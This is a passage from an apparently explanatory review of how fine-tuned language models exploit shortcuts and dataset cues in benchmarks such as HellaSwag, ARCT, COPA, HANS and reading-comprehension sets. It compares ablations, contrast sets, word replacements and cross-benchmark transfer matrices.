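HellaSwag also tests models on new topics, with half of its test questions coming from categories of activity or advice that never appear in the training data. BERT-Large scored 49.7% on familiar categories and 45.0% on new ones, while people did equally well on both. The drop shows that some of what BERT had learned was tied to particular topics. But the model kept about four fifths of its lead over chance, so most of what it had learned carried over, whether that was knowledge of the world or an ability to recognize machine-written text.

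### What happened when models caught up

The best models now score about as well as people on HellaSwag. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists 95.4% for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, tested three models on the full validation set without giving them any examples. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed options instead of writing text, scored 95.5%. The open-weight models Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B scored 94.9% and 82.9%. Even small open models in *Think Twice*, a 2026 technical report, score between about 67% and 81%, well above fine-tuned BERT-Large.

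In 2019, Zellers and colleagues had estimated what this would take. They plotted accuracy against computing time for the models of the day and extended the line to the human level, which it reached at a billion (10⁹) hours of pretraining on one graphics card. That is more than 100,000 years, though 100,000 such cards could do it in little more than a year. They assumed that neither algorithms nor computing would improve. Both did, so the rapid progress doesn't refute the forecast.

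HellaSwag's creators expected that solving it would require a model of the world rather than of language, but they allowed that future models might succeed by picking up on spurious patterns. There is now evidence that HellaSwag makes this possible. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check all 10,042 validation questions, and compared a sample of the results with human annotations. The model flagged grammatical errors or typos in 24.1% of the right answers and in 68.6% of the sets of wrong ones. It also classified 85.1% of the questions as having a wrong ending with an utterly implausible phrase, such as a recommendation to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". BERT had struggled to reject GPT's endings in 2019, but a model with a good command of English can easily detect many of these flaws.

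The researchers then removed the context and found that, on average, 68% of answers stayed the same. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, choosing the ending to which it assigned the highest probability, was about 84% accurate with the context and 62% without it. This test avoids the main weakness of the SWAG ablations because the same model answered both versions without being retrained on the altered one.

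However, the 68% includes wrong answers that stayed wrong, and it varies with the method. OLMo 2, another model of the same size, kept 74% of its answers when the researchers compared probabilities, but only 50% when they asked it to name the best option. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the model ignored the context when it was given, since the context and the quality of the writing will often favour the same ending. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that HellaSwag is a weak measure of common sense but may still be somewhat useful alongside other benchmarks.

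Their annotations also cast doubt on the highest scores. About 8% of the questions seem to have more than one correct option, and in another 1% or so the official answer is not the best one. A reader who judged only by meaning would probably get about half of the ambiguous questions wrong and score about 95%, roughly the human score. LLM Reference's *HellaSwag* leaderboard lists scores of up to 99.1%, from models that, like Jev, are built to pick an option. If the annotations are roughly right, a model needs stylistic cues or earlier exposure to the questions to score that high. Deußer and colleagues could not rule out that Jev had seen the questions before, and they advise caution about its results on any long-established English benchmark.

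### A direct measurement, with video in place of captions

Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, came closer to making the measurement that the SWAG ablations lacked. They tested the same VideoLLMs, language models that also take in video, with and without their main evidence, both before and after fine-tuning.

Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Something-Something v2 (SSv2), which contains short clips of people handling objects. The researchers turned the clips into multiple-choice questions with closely matched options, such as moving something left or right. To try to remove shortcuts, they asked the base model each question three times without the video and discarded the question if the model was right every time. They then trained the model with SFT on about 57,000 of the remaining questions. For an out-of-domain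 test, they used Perception Test, which has different videos and freely written questions, and filtered it the same way.

| Test and model | With video | Text only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSv2, base model | 49.1% | 19.3% | 29.8 points |
| SSv2, fine-tuned | 89.6% | 49.8% | 39.8 points |
| Perception Test, base model | 61.1% | 21.3% | 39.8 points |
| Perception Test, fine-tuned | 61.1% | 38.3% | 22.8 points |

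On SSv2, the model learned a text shortcut but also benefited more from the video, since the difference between the two scores grew by 10 points. On Perception Test, the difference shrank by 17 points and accuracy didn't improve. Shin and colleagues conclude that the shortcut coexists with the use of video on familiar data but replaces part of it on unfamiliar data.

They checked this by keeping the video in the input but blocking the text-processing part of the model from reading it. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 49.5% on SSv2 and 38.4% on Perception Test, almost exactly what it scored with text alone. So the video contributed to its answers on both tests.

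The shortcut on SSv2 is clearly real, because guessing would give only about 26%. The researchers do not identify the pattern behind it, but their description of the questions suggests one. Some groups of matched actions had only two members, so the researchers added two more options that are never correct in the dataset. These groups supply about 43% of the test questions. A model that learns to rule out the added options will get half of those questions right without seeing any frames. The base model had no chance to learn this, which may be why filtering with it failed to prevent the shortcut.

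The 17-point rise in the text-only score on the Perception Test probably overstates what the model learned to infer from the text. Each question has three options, so guessing would score about 33%. The base model scored only 21.3% because the filter had removed many of the questions it could answer from the text alone. Fine-tuning could therefore move the score back towards 33% just by changing the model's guesses, without teaching it a useful shortcut. The fine-tuned model scored 38.3%, only five points above chance.

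Perception Test was also one of the less favourable cases for fine-tuning. The model was tested on five other video benchmarks it had not trained on. Its accuracy rose by 1.8 to 11.8 points on four of them and fell by 1.5 points on the fifth, while its text-only score rose on all five. Fine-tuning on SSv2 therefore seems to have taught the model both a shortcut and something about reading video.

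The researchers' remedy, VETO, first finds the directions that text-only questions mostly occupy in the base model's internal activity. It then removes the part of each training update that would change the model's response along those directions. The resulting model scored 89.2% on SSv2 with the video but only 25.3% without it, and it scored 64.3% on Perception Test, so training could produce nearly all of the original gain without the shortcut.

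## What happens when the telltale words are balanced, removed or replaced?

A partial-input test shows how much a cue could contribute to a score. To find out how much a fine-tuned model depends on the cue, researchers can change the cue, keep the task the same and retest the model, as the second team did with "may" in the printer example. Scores fall to chance in some of these tests and barely change in others, depending on the task, the model and the training data.

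### Mirrored arguments

Performance collapsed most completely on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, in which a model has to find the unstated assumption, or warrant, behind an argument. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The model has to decide whether the warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google or that they all do. If they all do, people have no real choice, and the argument supports the opposite claim.

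In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) fine-tuned BERT-Large on the task's 1,210 training questions 20 times, with different random seeds. The median score was 71.2%, and five runs learned almost nothing, but the best run scored 77.0%, just three points below people with no training in the task. That score surprised them because the questions require world knowledge that the dataset doesn't supply.

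They suspected cues in the warrants, especially the word "not", and measured each word in two ways:

coverage = a / n  productivity = c / a

Here n is the number of questions, a is the number in which the word appears in only one of the two warrants, and c is the number of those in which that warrant is correct. Coverage measures how often a model could use the cue, and productivity measures how often using it would give the right answer. For "not", coverage was 64% and productivity was 61%. Someone who picked the warrant with "not" on those questions and guessed on the rest would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%.

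On the test questions alone, however, the productivity of "not" was only 52%, so this rule would score less than 52% there and the word cannot explain BERT's result by itself. Niven and Kao describe it as one of many cues, along with common words such as "is" and "do" and pairs such as "will not".

When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone, its best run scored 71.2%. Adding the reason raised the best score by about four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. They added both gains to the warrants-only score and concluded that cues accounted for the whole 77%. That sum is unreliable because it uses the best of 20 unstable runs for each score. The median run with the reason and the warrants scored 57.4%, less than the median with the warrants alone.

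Their mirrored test set is much better evidence. They added a copy of every question with the claim negated and the answer reversed. For example, the warrant that all other search engines redirect to Google is right when the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, and wrong when the claim is that it is not. Each warrant is now right once and wrong once, so any rule that looks only at the warrants scores exactly 50%. BERT, still trained on questions with the original cues, scored a median of 50.5% and at best 53.3%. A model that solved 1% of the questions and got half of the rest right would score 50.5%.

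Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. For this model and this small training set, the mirrored test supports that conclusion. But the test includes negated claims, and a model that understood the rest of the argument but overlooked the negation would also score 50%.

The task's creators, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), had tried something similar in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*. They added mirrored copies to the training data, and their neural networks then did no better than guessing. They took this as a sign that nobody could solve the task just by looking at words and phrases. Niven and Kao's results make it seem at least as likely that the mirrored copies had removed the cues these networks were able to learn.

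### What mirroring left in place

Balancing the words in the warrants does not balance every combination of warrant and claim. *Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco et al., 2021) evaluates RoBERTa-Large, a BERT-like model with improved pretraining, on the mirrored dataset. The model scored 83.1%, far above BERT's chance-level result, and still scored 78.5% when the reason was withheld in training and testing.

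The model scored 50% without the claim, but the dataset's design guarantees this, because a question and its mirrored copy have the same reason and warrants but opposite answers. Any remaining shortcut must therefore involve the claim. Niven and Kao had also seen BERT rise above chance when they trained it on mirrored data, which they attributed to regularities in how claims and warrants go together.

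Some of these regularities may be common sense. A person told only that Google is a harmful monopoly would probably pick the warrant in which every other search engine redirects to Google. So the 78.5% result shows that a model can answer most questions without following the argument from reason to claim, but it doesn't show that the model relies on wording.

Branco and colleagues ran similar tests on three other tasks: PIQA (practical problems in the physical world), ARC (school science questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). They also used a program called TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms to find a version the model gets wrong.

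| Task (chance level) | Full question | Part withheld | After word replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored arguments (50%) | 83.1% | 78.5% (no reason) | 47.6% |
| PIQA (50%) | 79.5% | 73.5% (no goal) | 30.6% |
| ARC (25%) | 43.5% | 24.5% (no question) | 15.7% |
| CommonsenseQA (20%) | 73.8% | 21.8% (no question) | 53.6% |

Fine-tuned RoBERTa relied much more on the answer options alone in PIQA than in CommonsenseQA. On PIQA, it could usually pick the right solution without seeing the goal, but on CommonsenseQA it needed the question for almost all of its correct answers.

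The last column is harder to interpret because TextFooler searches for the replacements that lower accuracy the most, which is why accuracy can fall well below chance. The scores are therefore a worst case, and some replacements may also have changed the meaning. Still, RoBERTa's answers are clearly fragile. In one science question, changing "ability" to "capacity" in a wrong option made the model choose it.

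Branco and colleagues then used Niven and Kao's measures to search for single-word cues and found none strong enough to explain the results. They also checked whether test questions had appeared in the models' pretraining data and found that any overlap made little difference, except possibly on ARC. They suspect that the models use more complex shortcuts, which is plausible, but they did not identify any.

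The researchers also tested each fine-tuned model on the other tasks without more training. The model trained on CommonsenseQA did best overall, with 62.7% on the mirrored arguments, 68.7% on PIQA and 38.4% on ARC. The one trained on PIQA scored 23.0% on ARC, slightly below chance. These results fit the idea that CommonsenseQA contains fewer shortcuts, but it also covers a wider range of knowledge, which would also help a model on other tasks.

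### Training on balanced causal questions

Niven and Kao tested BERT without its cues, but a model might still have learned the task if its training data had contained no such cues. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, tested this on COPA, a set of 1,000 questions about everyday causes and effects. In one question, a woman hummed to herself, and the model has to choose whether it is more likely that she was in a good mood or that she was nervous.

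The options alone contained clues to some of the answers. RoBERTa-Large scored 59.6% when trained and tested without the first sentence, compared with 50% for guessing. One clue was the word "a", which appeared in only one of the two options in 21.2% of the training questions. That option was right 57.5% of the time.

To balance the training data, Kavumba and colleagues had five fluent English speakers write a new first sentence for each of the 500 training questions, so that the wrong option became the right one. For example, if the new sentence says that the woman trembled, the more likely cause is that she was nervous. Each option is then right once and wrong once, so its words no longer predict the answer. The new questions were almost as easy for people, who scored 97% on a sample of them and 100% on a sample of the originals.

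The researchers left COPA's 500 test questions unchanged but divided them into two groups. The 190 "easy" questions were those RoBERTa had answered correctly from the options alone in all three training runs, and the other 310 were "hard". Because the balanced data had twice as many questions as the original, they also trained models on half of it.

| Model and training data | All test questions | Easy | Hard |
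|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 500 original questions | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT, 500 balanced questions | 74.3% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
| BERT, 1,000 balanced questions | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, 500 original questions | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa, 500 balanced questions | 86.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa, 1,000 balanced questions | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

RoBERTa scored higher after training on the full balanced set than on the original data, and the gap between easy and hard questions disappeared. The improvement may come from having twice as many examples, since with the same number of examples the balanced data gave a slightly lower score. Neither model needed the cues to do well, but both used them when they were available. This includes RoBERTa, although Kavumba and colleagues say in their summary that it did not appear to use them.

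By a rough calculation, little of BERT's gain depended on the cues. Before any training on COPA, BERT-Large could score 65.0% by using its pretrained ability to judge whether one sentence plausibly follows another. Fine-tuning on 500 original questions added 11.5 points, and fine-tuning on 500 balanced questions added 9.3. About four fifths of the gain therefore remained when the cues were balanced, though the scores vary by two or three points between runs.

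Kavumba and colleagues think BERT did so much better here than on the mirrored arguments partly because COPA is an easier task, since a model can solve much of it by association. Earlier systems that mainly counted how often words occur together had scored between 63% and 71%. They also point out that BERT tends to overlook negation, which the mirrored arguments depend on. If the first explanation is right, balanced training taught BERT to match the first sentence with the option that goes with it. That uses the whole question, but it may still fall short of causal reasoning.

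### Word overlap as a cue

A cue can also be a relation between two sentences. In MultiNLI, hypotheses that reuse the premise's words are usually entailments, so a model could learn to answer "entailment" whenever the words overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to detect three versions of this rule:

- The lexical overlap heuristic treats any hypothesis made from the premise's words as an entailment. It wrongly infers "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor".
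- The subsequence heuristic accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise. It wrongly infers "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".
- The constituent heuristic accepts any complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. It wrongly infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 sentence pairs in HANS from templates. For each heuristic, half of the pairs are entailments, where the heuristic gives the right answer, and half are non-entailments, where it gives the wrong one. BERT-Base, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. Its scores on HANS were as follows.

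| Heuristic | When the heuristic is right | When the heuristic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50% in every cell. BERT's six scores average about 55%, but the separate scores show that it answered "entailment" almost every time. It got 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object. It did better in a few cases, such as clauses introduced by "if" or "unless", where it rejected about half of the false inferences. These figures describe one fine-tuned model, and HANS scores vary with model size, training length and the random seed.

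The sentences are unusual, and crowd workers found them harder than MultiNLI, scoring 76%, while three people with training in linguistics averaged 97%. The crowd workers did equally well on entailments and non-entailments, so difficulty alone would not explain why BERT's errors were nearly all in one of the two categories.

McCoy and colleagues blame the training data more than the model. MultiNLI's training set has 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of these, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could classify them correctly with a second shortcut based on negation and keep using the overlap heuristic elsewhere.

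To test this explanation, the researchers added 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates to the training data. BERT then scored about 100% on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI score did not fall. BERT could clearly represent the necessary grammar, but it might have memorised the templates, so the researchers repeated the experiment with some sentence types withheld from training.

After the extra training, accuracy rose from 1% to 93% on one type of example withheld from that training, in which "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" does not entail "The senator saw the actor". But the extra training replaced a broad shortcut with a narrower one when the added examples labeled every passive sentence "non-entailment". BERT then rejected every true entailment with a passive sentence, though it had accepted all of them before.

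The improvement also partly carried over to a separate dataset of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. On pairs with high overlap but no entailment, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### Small edits that change the answer

HANS tests for rules its makers chose in advance, using sentences built from templates. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a more general test that stays closer to the original data. Experts make small edits to a test question that usually change the right answer but keep most of the wording. The original question and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model that relies on words the experts left unchanged will tend to repeat the original answer.

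The researchers built contrast sets for ten existing datasets and measured consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. Three of the datasets illustrate how much the results varied.

| Task and fine-tuned model | Original test | Edited questions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (IMDb, BERT) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
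| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ, RoBERTa) | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Is a sentence true of two pictures? (NLVR2, LXMERT) | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

Each IMDb set has one original review and one edited version with the opposite label, so a model that ignored the edits would have a consistency of zero, and one that guessed would get 25%. BERT scored 77.8%, so it responded to the edits in most sets. Consistency scores are not directly comparable across tasks, partly because a model must get every question in a set right and BoolQ has almost five edited questions per set.

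Scores could also fall because the edited examples are harder, so Gardner and colleagues tested people on four of the datasets. On IMDb, people scored 94.3% on original reviews and 93.9% on edited ones, while BERT lost almost 10 points. On Quoref, where the task is to work out whom or what a passage refers to, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1. Difficulty may explain part of the drop on Quoref, but it can't explain much of the drop on IMDb.

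Comparing different types of edits can show what a model relied on. The original questions in DROP, which are about numbers and events in a passage, usually mention events in the same order as the passage. The model's score, which gives partial credit, fell from 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the edited questions. It was 67.5 on edits that added a reasoning step and 47.3 on edits that changed the order of events. This suggests that the model relied partly on order, since difficulty with longer reasoning alone would probably not produce this pattern.

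Passing such a test proves less than failing it, because nobody can write every possible edit. Gardner and colleagues therefore say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". In one IMDb example, the editor made a review positive by changing "promising" to "perfect" and describing a deep connection instead of a miserable failure. A model that only counted favourable and unfavourable words could classify both versions correctly.

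### New words for the same problem

Recent studies have replaced words in problems generated by a program, so the right answer doesn't depend on an editor's judgment. Jiang and Zhai rewrote their puzzles about who stands in front of whom, replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right". The puzzles had between 4 and 1,024 people, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model | Front/behind | Left/right |
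|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 94.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6% | 64.2% |

The change hurt the two best models and helped the other three, so the new words did not simply make the task harder. GPT-4.1 seems to have become biased towards "yes", which it answered for 78% of the left/right puzzles although it was right for only half. When Jiang and Zhai turned some of the statements round, the model's accuracy rose to 83.8%, so it could evidently solve more of these puzzles than its first score suggested.

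In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) applied a similar idea to CLADDER, the generator of causal questions that Clarke and colleagues used for fine-tuning. They replaced meaningful names like "smoking" and "cancer" with placeholders like X₁ and X₂, and left the probabilities and causal structure unchanged. On questions about the effect of an intervention, average accuracy fell from 61.8% to 54.2% for five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 57.5% for nine larger ones. Random guessing would get about 50% of these yes/no questions right, so the smaller models' lead over chance shrank from about 12 percentage points to 4.

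Yu and Zhou conclude that the models rely on memorised associations between familiar words. The drop is consistent with that, but the replacements sometimes did more than hide the names. In one example, the question gives probabilities for people who "drink coffee" and then asks whether "X₂ coffee" increases the chance of ringing X₁. The program had replaced "drinking" but not "drink", so the model has to work out that "X₂ coffee" means drinking coffee. Yu and Zhou acknowledge some awkward grammar but argue that it cannot be the main cause of the drop.

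Their main check used CLADDER questions with invented words for names. Replacing those words with placeholders did not change accuracy on average, which they take as evidence that the loss of meaning caused the original drop. But the models were already near chance on these questions or gave almost the same answer every time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The check therefore cannot rule out that the replacements themselves lower accuracy. The same problem affects the comparison with questions that ask only about observed probabilities, where the five smaller models scored 50.8% with the original names and 51.2% with placeholders.

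Yu and Zhou also report much larger drops on two commonsense benchmarks, CRASS and e-CARE. For the nine larger models, average accuracy fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE. But on these benchmarks they replaced every noun. Common sense about a hammer and a toe doesn't help when the text contains only X₁ and X₂, so the drop doesn't show whether the models had relied on shortcuts or on knowledge that the task legitimately requires.

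One result suggests that a model can solve the CLADDER questions even when placeholders replace the names. When Yu and Zhou put five solved examples with ordinary names into the prompt, Qwen2.5-14B scored 72.2% on the questions with placeholders, compared with 64.0% on the original wording without examples. The other four models they tested this way showed no such gain.

Neither study had fine-tuned these models on the task. The results show that the models depend on wording, but not whether that dependence came from pretraining, later general training or the way they were prompted. A direct test of fine-tuning would compare how replacing the words affects a model before and after fine-tuning, or fine-tune a model on some words and test it on others.

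Jiang and Zhai did the latter in a separate experiment with Qwen3.5-9B. They used SFT to train it on ordering puzzles with other relation words and kept "in front of" and "behind" for testing. Models trained in three different ways all scored 100% on the trained relation words. On front/behind puzzles, they scored between 54.5% and 56.4%, compared with 55.6% for the base model, so almost none of their skill carried over to new words for the same relation.

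A version trained with reinforcement learning reached 81.2% on the front/behind puzzles, which shows that a model of this size can improve on puzzles with these words without training on those words. The result does not establish which training method is better, because this version's training data, objective and computing budget were different.

### Sentence patterns tied to a topic

Fine-tuning can also tie knowledge to the grammatical form of a sentence. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) planted such a link on purpose. They took facts from Wikipedia that connect two things, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre, and assigned each type of fact its own sentence pattern, defined by a sequence of parts of speech. They kept the wording deliberately vague, describing a place, for example, only as "generally understood to have a fundamental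 association with" its country.

They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 such examples. They then asked for the same facts in either the usual pattern or one from another topic. They also replaced key words with synonyms, opposites or random words of the same grammatical type, or paraphrased the whole sentence. The 13-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gave the right answer at these rates.

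| Wording of the test sentence | Topic's own pattern | Another topic's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Opposites | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

The model lost more than half of its accuracy when the pattern changed, even though the fact was the same. The smaller models lost 51 and 41 points in the same comparison, so size did not solve the problem. In the usual pattern, the model was equally accurate with synonyms and opposites, which suggests that its answers depended little on what the sentence said about the two things. The wording still had to make some sense, because random words in the right pattern reduced accuracy to 13%.

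Shaib and colleagues interpret this as a spurious correlation between grammar and topic that can override meaning. Their vague wording makes that conclusion less secure, because many things have a "fundamental association" with a given place, and the sentence pattern was the main sign in the training data of which one the model should name. A model that read the pattern as part of the question was using the only clear information it had. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can teach a model to use a sentence pattern this way, but not that the model would prefer the pattern if the words made the question clear.

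## Does the gain carry over to another benchmark of the same skill?

Editing a benchmark's questions shows what a model relied on within that benchmark. To find out whether its gain carries over, researchers can test the model on other benchmarks for the same skill. Zellers and colleagues tested a SWAG-trained model on HellaSwag, but with only one pair of benchmarks it was hard to separate the effect of losing cues from the effect of changing the subject. Researchers can compare more benchmarks with a transfer matrix, in which they fine-tune a separate copy of a model on each of several benchmarks and then test every copy on all of them.

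### Five tests of common sense

Shen and Kejriwal (2023) argue in *An experimental study measuring the generalization of fine‐tuned language representation models* that if a model has learned common sense, it should not lose too much performance on other commonsense benchmarks, at least in aggregate, whichever one it was trained on.

Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, had already built a matrix from five multiple-choice benchmarks. These were HellaSwag, PIQA (practical problems), aNLI (picking the event that best explains two observations), Social IQA (people's motives and reactions) and CycIC (general knowledge mixed with simple logic). They used a public ensemble of RoBERTa models and changed the format of the questions but not their content. Bold marks the in-domain scores in the table.

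| Trained on | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQA | CycIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | **81.9%** | 61.1% | 70.2% | 53.1% | 44.2% |
| HellaSwag | 68.1% | **83.5%** | 69.9% | 51.5% | 35.1% |
| PIQA | 68.0% | 56.4% | **75.6%** | 51.0% | 37.1% |
| Social IQA | 68.8% | 60.4% | 68.7% | **76.9%** | 50.8% |
| CycIC | 62.8% | 49.0% | 62.8% | 49.3% | **81.1%** |
| (Guessing) | 50% | 25% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

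Comparisons within a column are more informative than comparisons along a row, because every copy in a column answered the same questions, while the tests along a row differ in difficulty and number of options. In all five columns, the copy trained on the benchmark itself did best, and the 20 differences between these copies and the others were all statistically significant at the 1% level.

Kejriwal and Shen summarised each drop as a performance loss:

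PL = (in-domain accuracy − out-of-domain accuracy) / in-domain accuracy

On CycIC, the HellaSwag copy scored 35.1% and the CycIC copy 81.1%, a loss of 46.0/81.1, or 56.7%, which is the largest in the matrix. The smallest is 7.1%, for the aNLI copy on PIQA. But this measure isn't adjusted for chance. A model that only guessed would lose 34% on PIQA, which has two options, and 75% on CycIC, which has five. A fairer measure is the share of the in-domain copy's lead over chance that remains. On average, the four copies trained on other benchmarks kept about 70% of that lead on PIQA, just over half on aNLI and HellaSwag, 41% on Social IQA and 36% on CycIC.

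Fine-tuning may not have produced the part that remained. The copies trained on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQA scored within a point of one another on aNLI, although PIQA covers household tips and Social IQA covers social situations. If the choice of training data hardly matters, the shared score probably comes mostly from RoBERTa's pretraining and from training in choosing between options. The matrix has no row for RoBERTa before fine-tuning, which would have measured this.

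Kejriwal and Shen concluded that dataset bias is the most plausible explanation of the losses. They considered whether differences in difficulty could explain them, but the in-domain scores are fairly close. They also expected training on broad benchmarks to transfer better than training on narrow ones, and found little sign of it. But they did not address the possibility that 33,000 questions about social situations can teach a model something about social situations. The other copies weren't trained on those questions, so their lower scores on Social IQA reflect a lack of that knowledge as well as unfamiliarity with the dataset's cues.

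Answers to individual questions don't show what a copy learned either. One PIQA question asks whether the filling of a hard-shelled taco goes "onto" or "into" the shell. The copy trained on PIQA got it right, and the other four got it wrong. That copy may have learned to think about containers, or how PIQA's writers turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Five tests of reading

*What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (Sen and Saffari, 2020) presents a similar matrix for reading comprehension. The model receives a question and a passage, and either marks the words in the passage that answer the question or labels the question unanswerable. Sen and Saffari converted five datasets to one format and fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT-Base on each. They scored answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the expected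 one, as "Charles III" does with "King Charles III".

| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | **75.6** | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | **58.7** | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | **73.5** | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | **33.3** | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | **60.1** |

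The copy fine-tuned on SQuAD fell short of the in-domain scores by 17.2 points on average, and the one fine-tuned on QuAC by 36.9. QuAC's questions come from conversations that the researchers had removed, so even the copy fine-tuned on it scored only 33.3 there. A pretrained BERT has no way of marking an answer in a passage until fine-tuning adds one. Something useful must therefore have carried over from one dataset to another.

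Part of the gain that carried over probably came from a shortcut. Sen and Saffari counted how many of the five copies answered each question correctly and compared this with the share of the question's words that also appear in the passage. When more of the words overlapped, more copies found the right answer. On unanswerable questions, however, more overlap led more copies to give an answer where none existed. We would expect both results if all five copies had learned to look for the sentence most like the question. This shortcut helps somewhat on every dataset in the matrix, so even the off-diagonal scores overstate how well the copies could read.

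Other tests on the same copies support the same conclusion. When the researchers cut each question down to its first word, such as "who" or "when", the Natural Questions copy's score fell from 73.5 to 50.3. A simple program that answered "who" with the first person named in the passage, and "when" with the first date, scored 35.9. Some of the copy's 50.3 may come from unanswerable questions, where declining to answer counts as correct. The SQuAD copy's score fell further, from 75.6 to 22.8, so it depended more on the full question.

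BERT-Base is small, and *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) found that larger models are much less prone to rely on word overlap. But larger models still lose a lot of accuracy between datasets. Štefánik and colleagues tested an ELECTRA-Large model that gave exactly the right answer to 89.3% of in-domain questions, but only 35.9% to 62.2% of questions in five other datasets. For each of five known shortcuts, they also measured how much the model's accuracy fell on questions where the shortcut does not work. The fall was at least 11% for a shortcut based on answer length, 5% for one based on the distance between the answer and the question's words, and under 2% for the other three. These are minimum estimates, but they are small compared with the losses of 30% to 60% between datasets. Most of the loss must have other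 causes, whether shortcuts nobody has listed or real differences between the datasets' questions.

### Lighter training and unfamiliar answers

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every parameter of a model, which might tie the model too closely to its training data. Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models*, compared it with lighter methods such as prefix-tuning, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains only a short series of vectors that steer the model. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the best accuracy but generalized poorly to answers that had not occurred in training. Prefix-tuning came close in accuracy, generalized better to new answers, and held up better when the researchers split the data to make the test harder. New answers are a smaller change than a new benchmark, but the results suggest that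 part of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning is specific to the answers seen in training.

The words in those answers are an obvious possible explanation for the gain. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) used Gardner and colleagues' z-test to find the words most closely tied to right or wrong options in two multiple-choice reading datasets, RACE and ReClor. The test identifies possible cues but doesn't measure how much of a gain they explain. *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2022) replaced verbs and nouns with synonyms in questions and answers about pictures, and every model tested did drastically worse. But the synonyms came from an online paraphrasing tool, which turned "He's about to start singing" into "He's around to begin singing", so bad English may have caused some of the drop.

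Keeping words out of the training data avoids that problem. *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (2025) splits an inference dataset so that, for each grammatical construction, the test questions share no verbs with the training questions. A model can't do well on such a test by remembering which verbs went with which label, although it can still use cues in the other words.

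### Training on half of a benchmark

The matrices above come from models that are old and small by today's standards. Spiesberger and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and two Qwen models for what they call shallow generalization, where gains carry over to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

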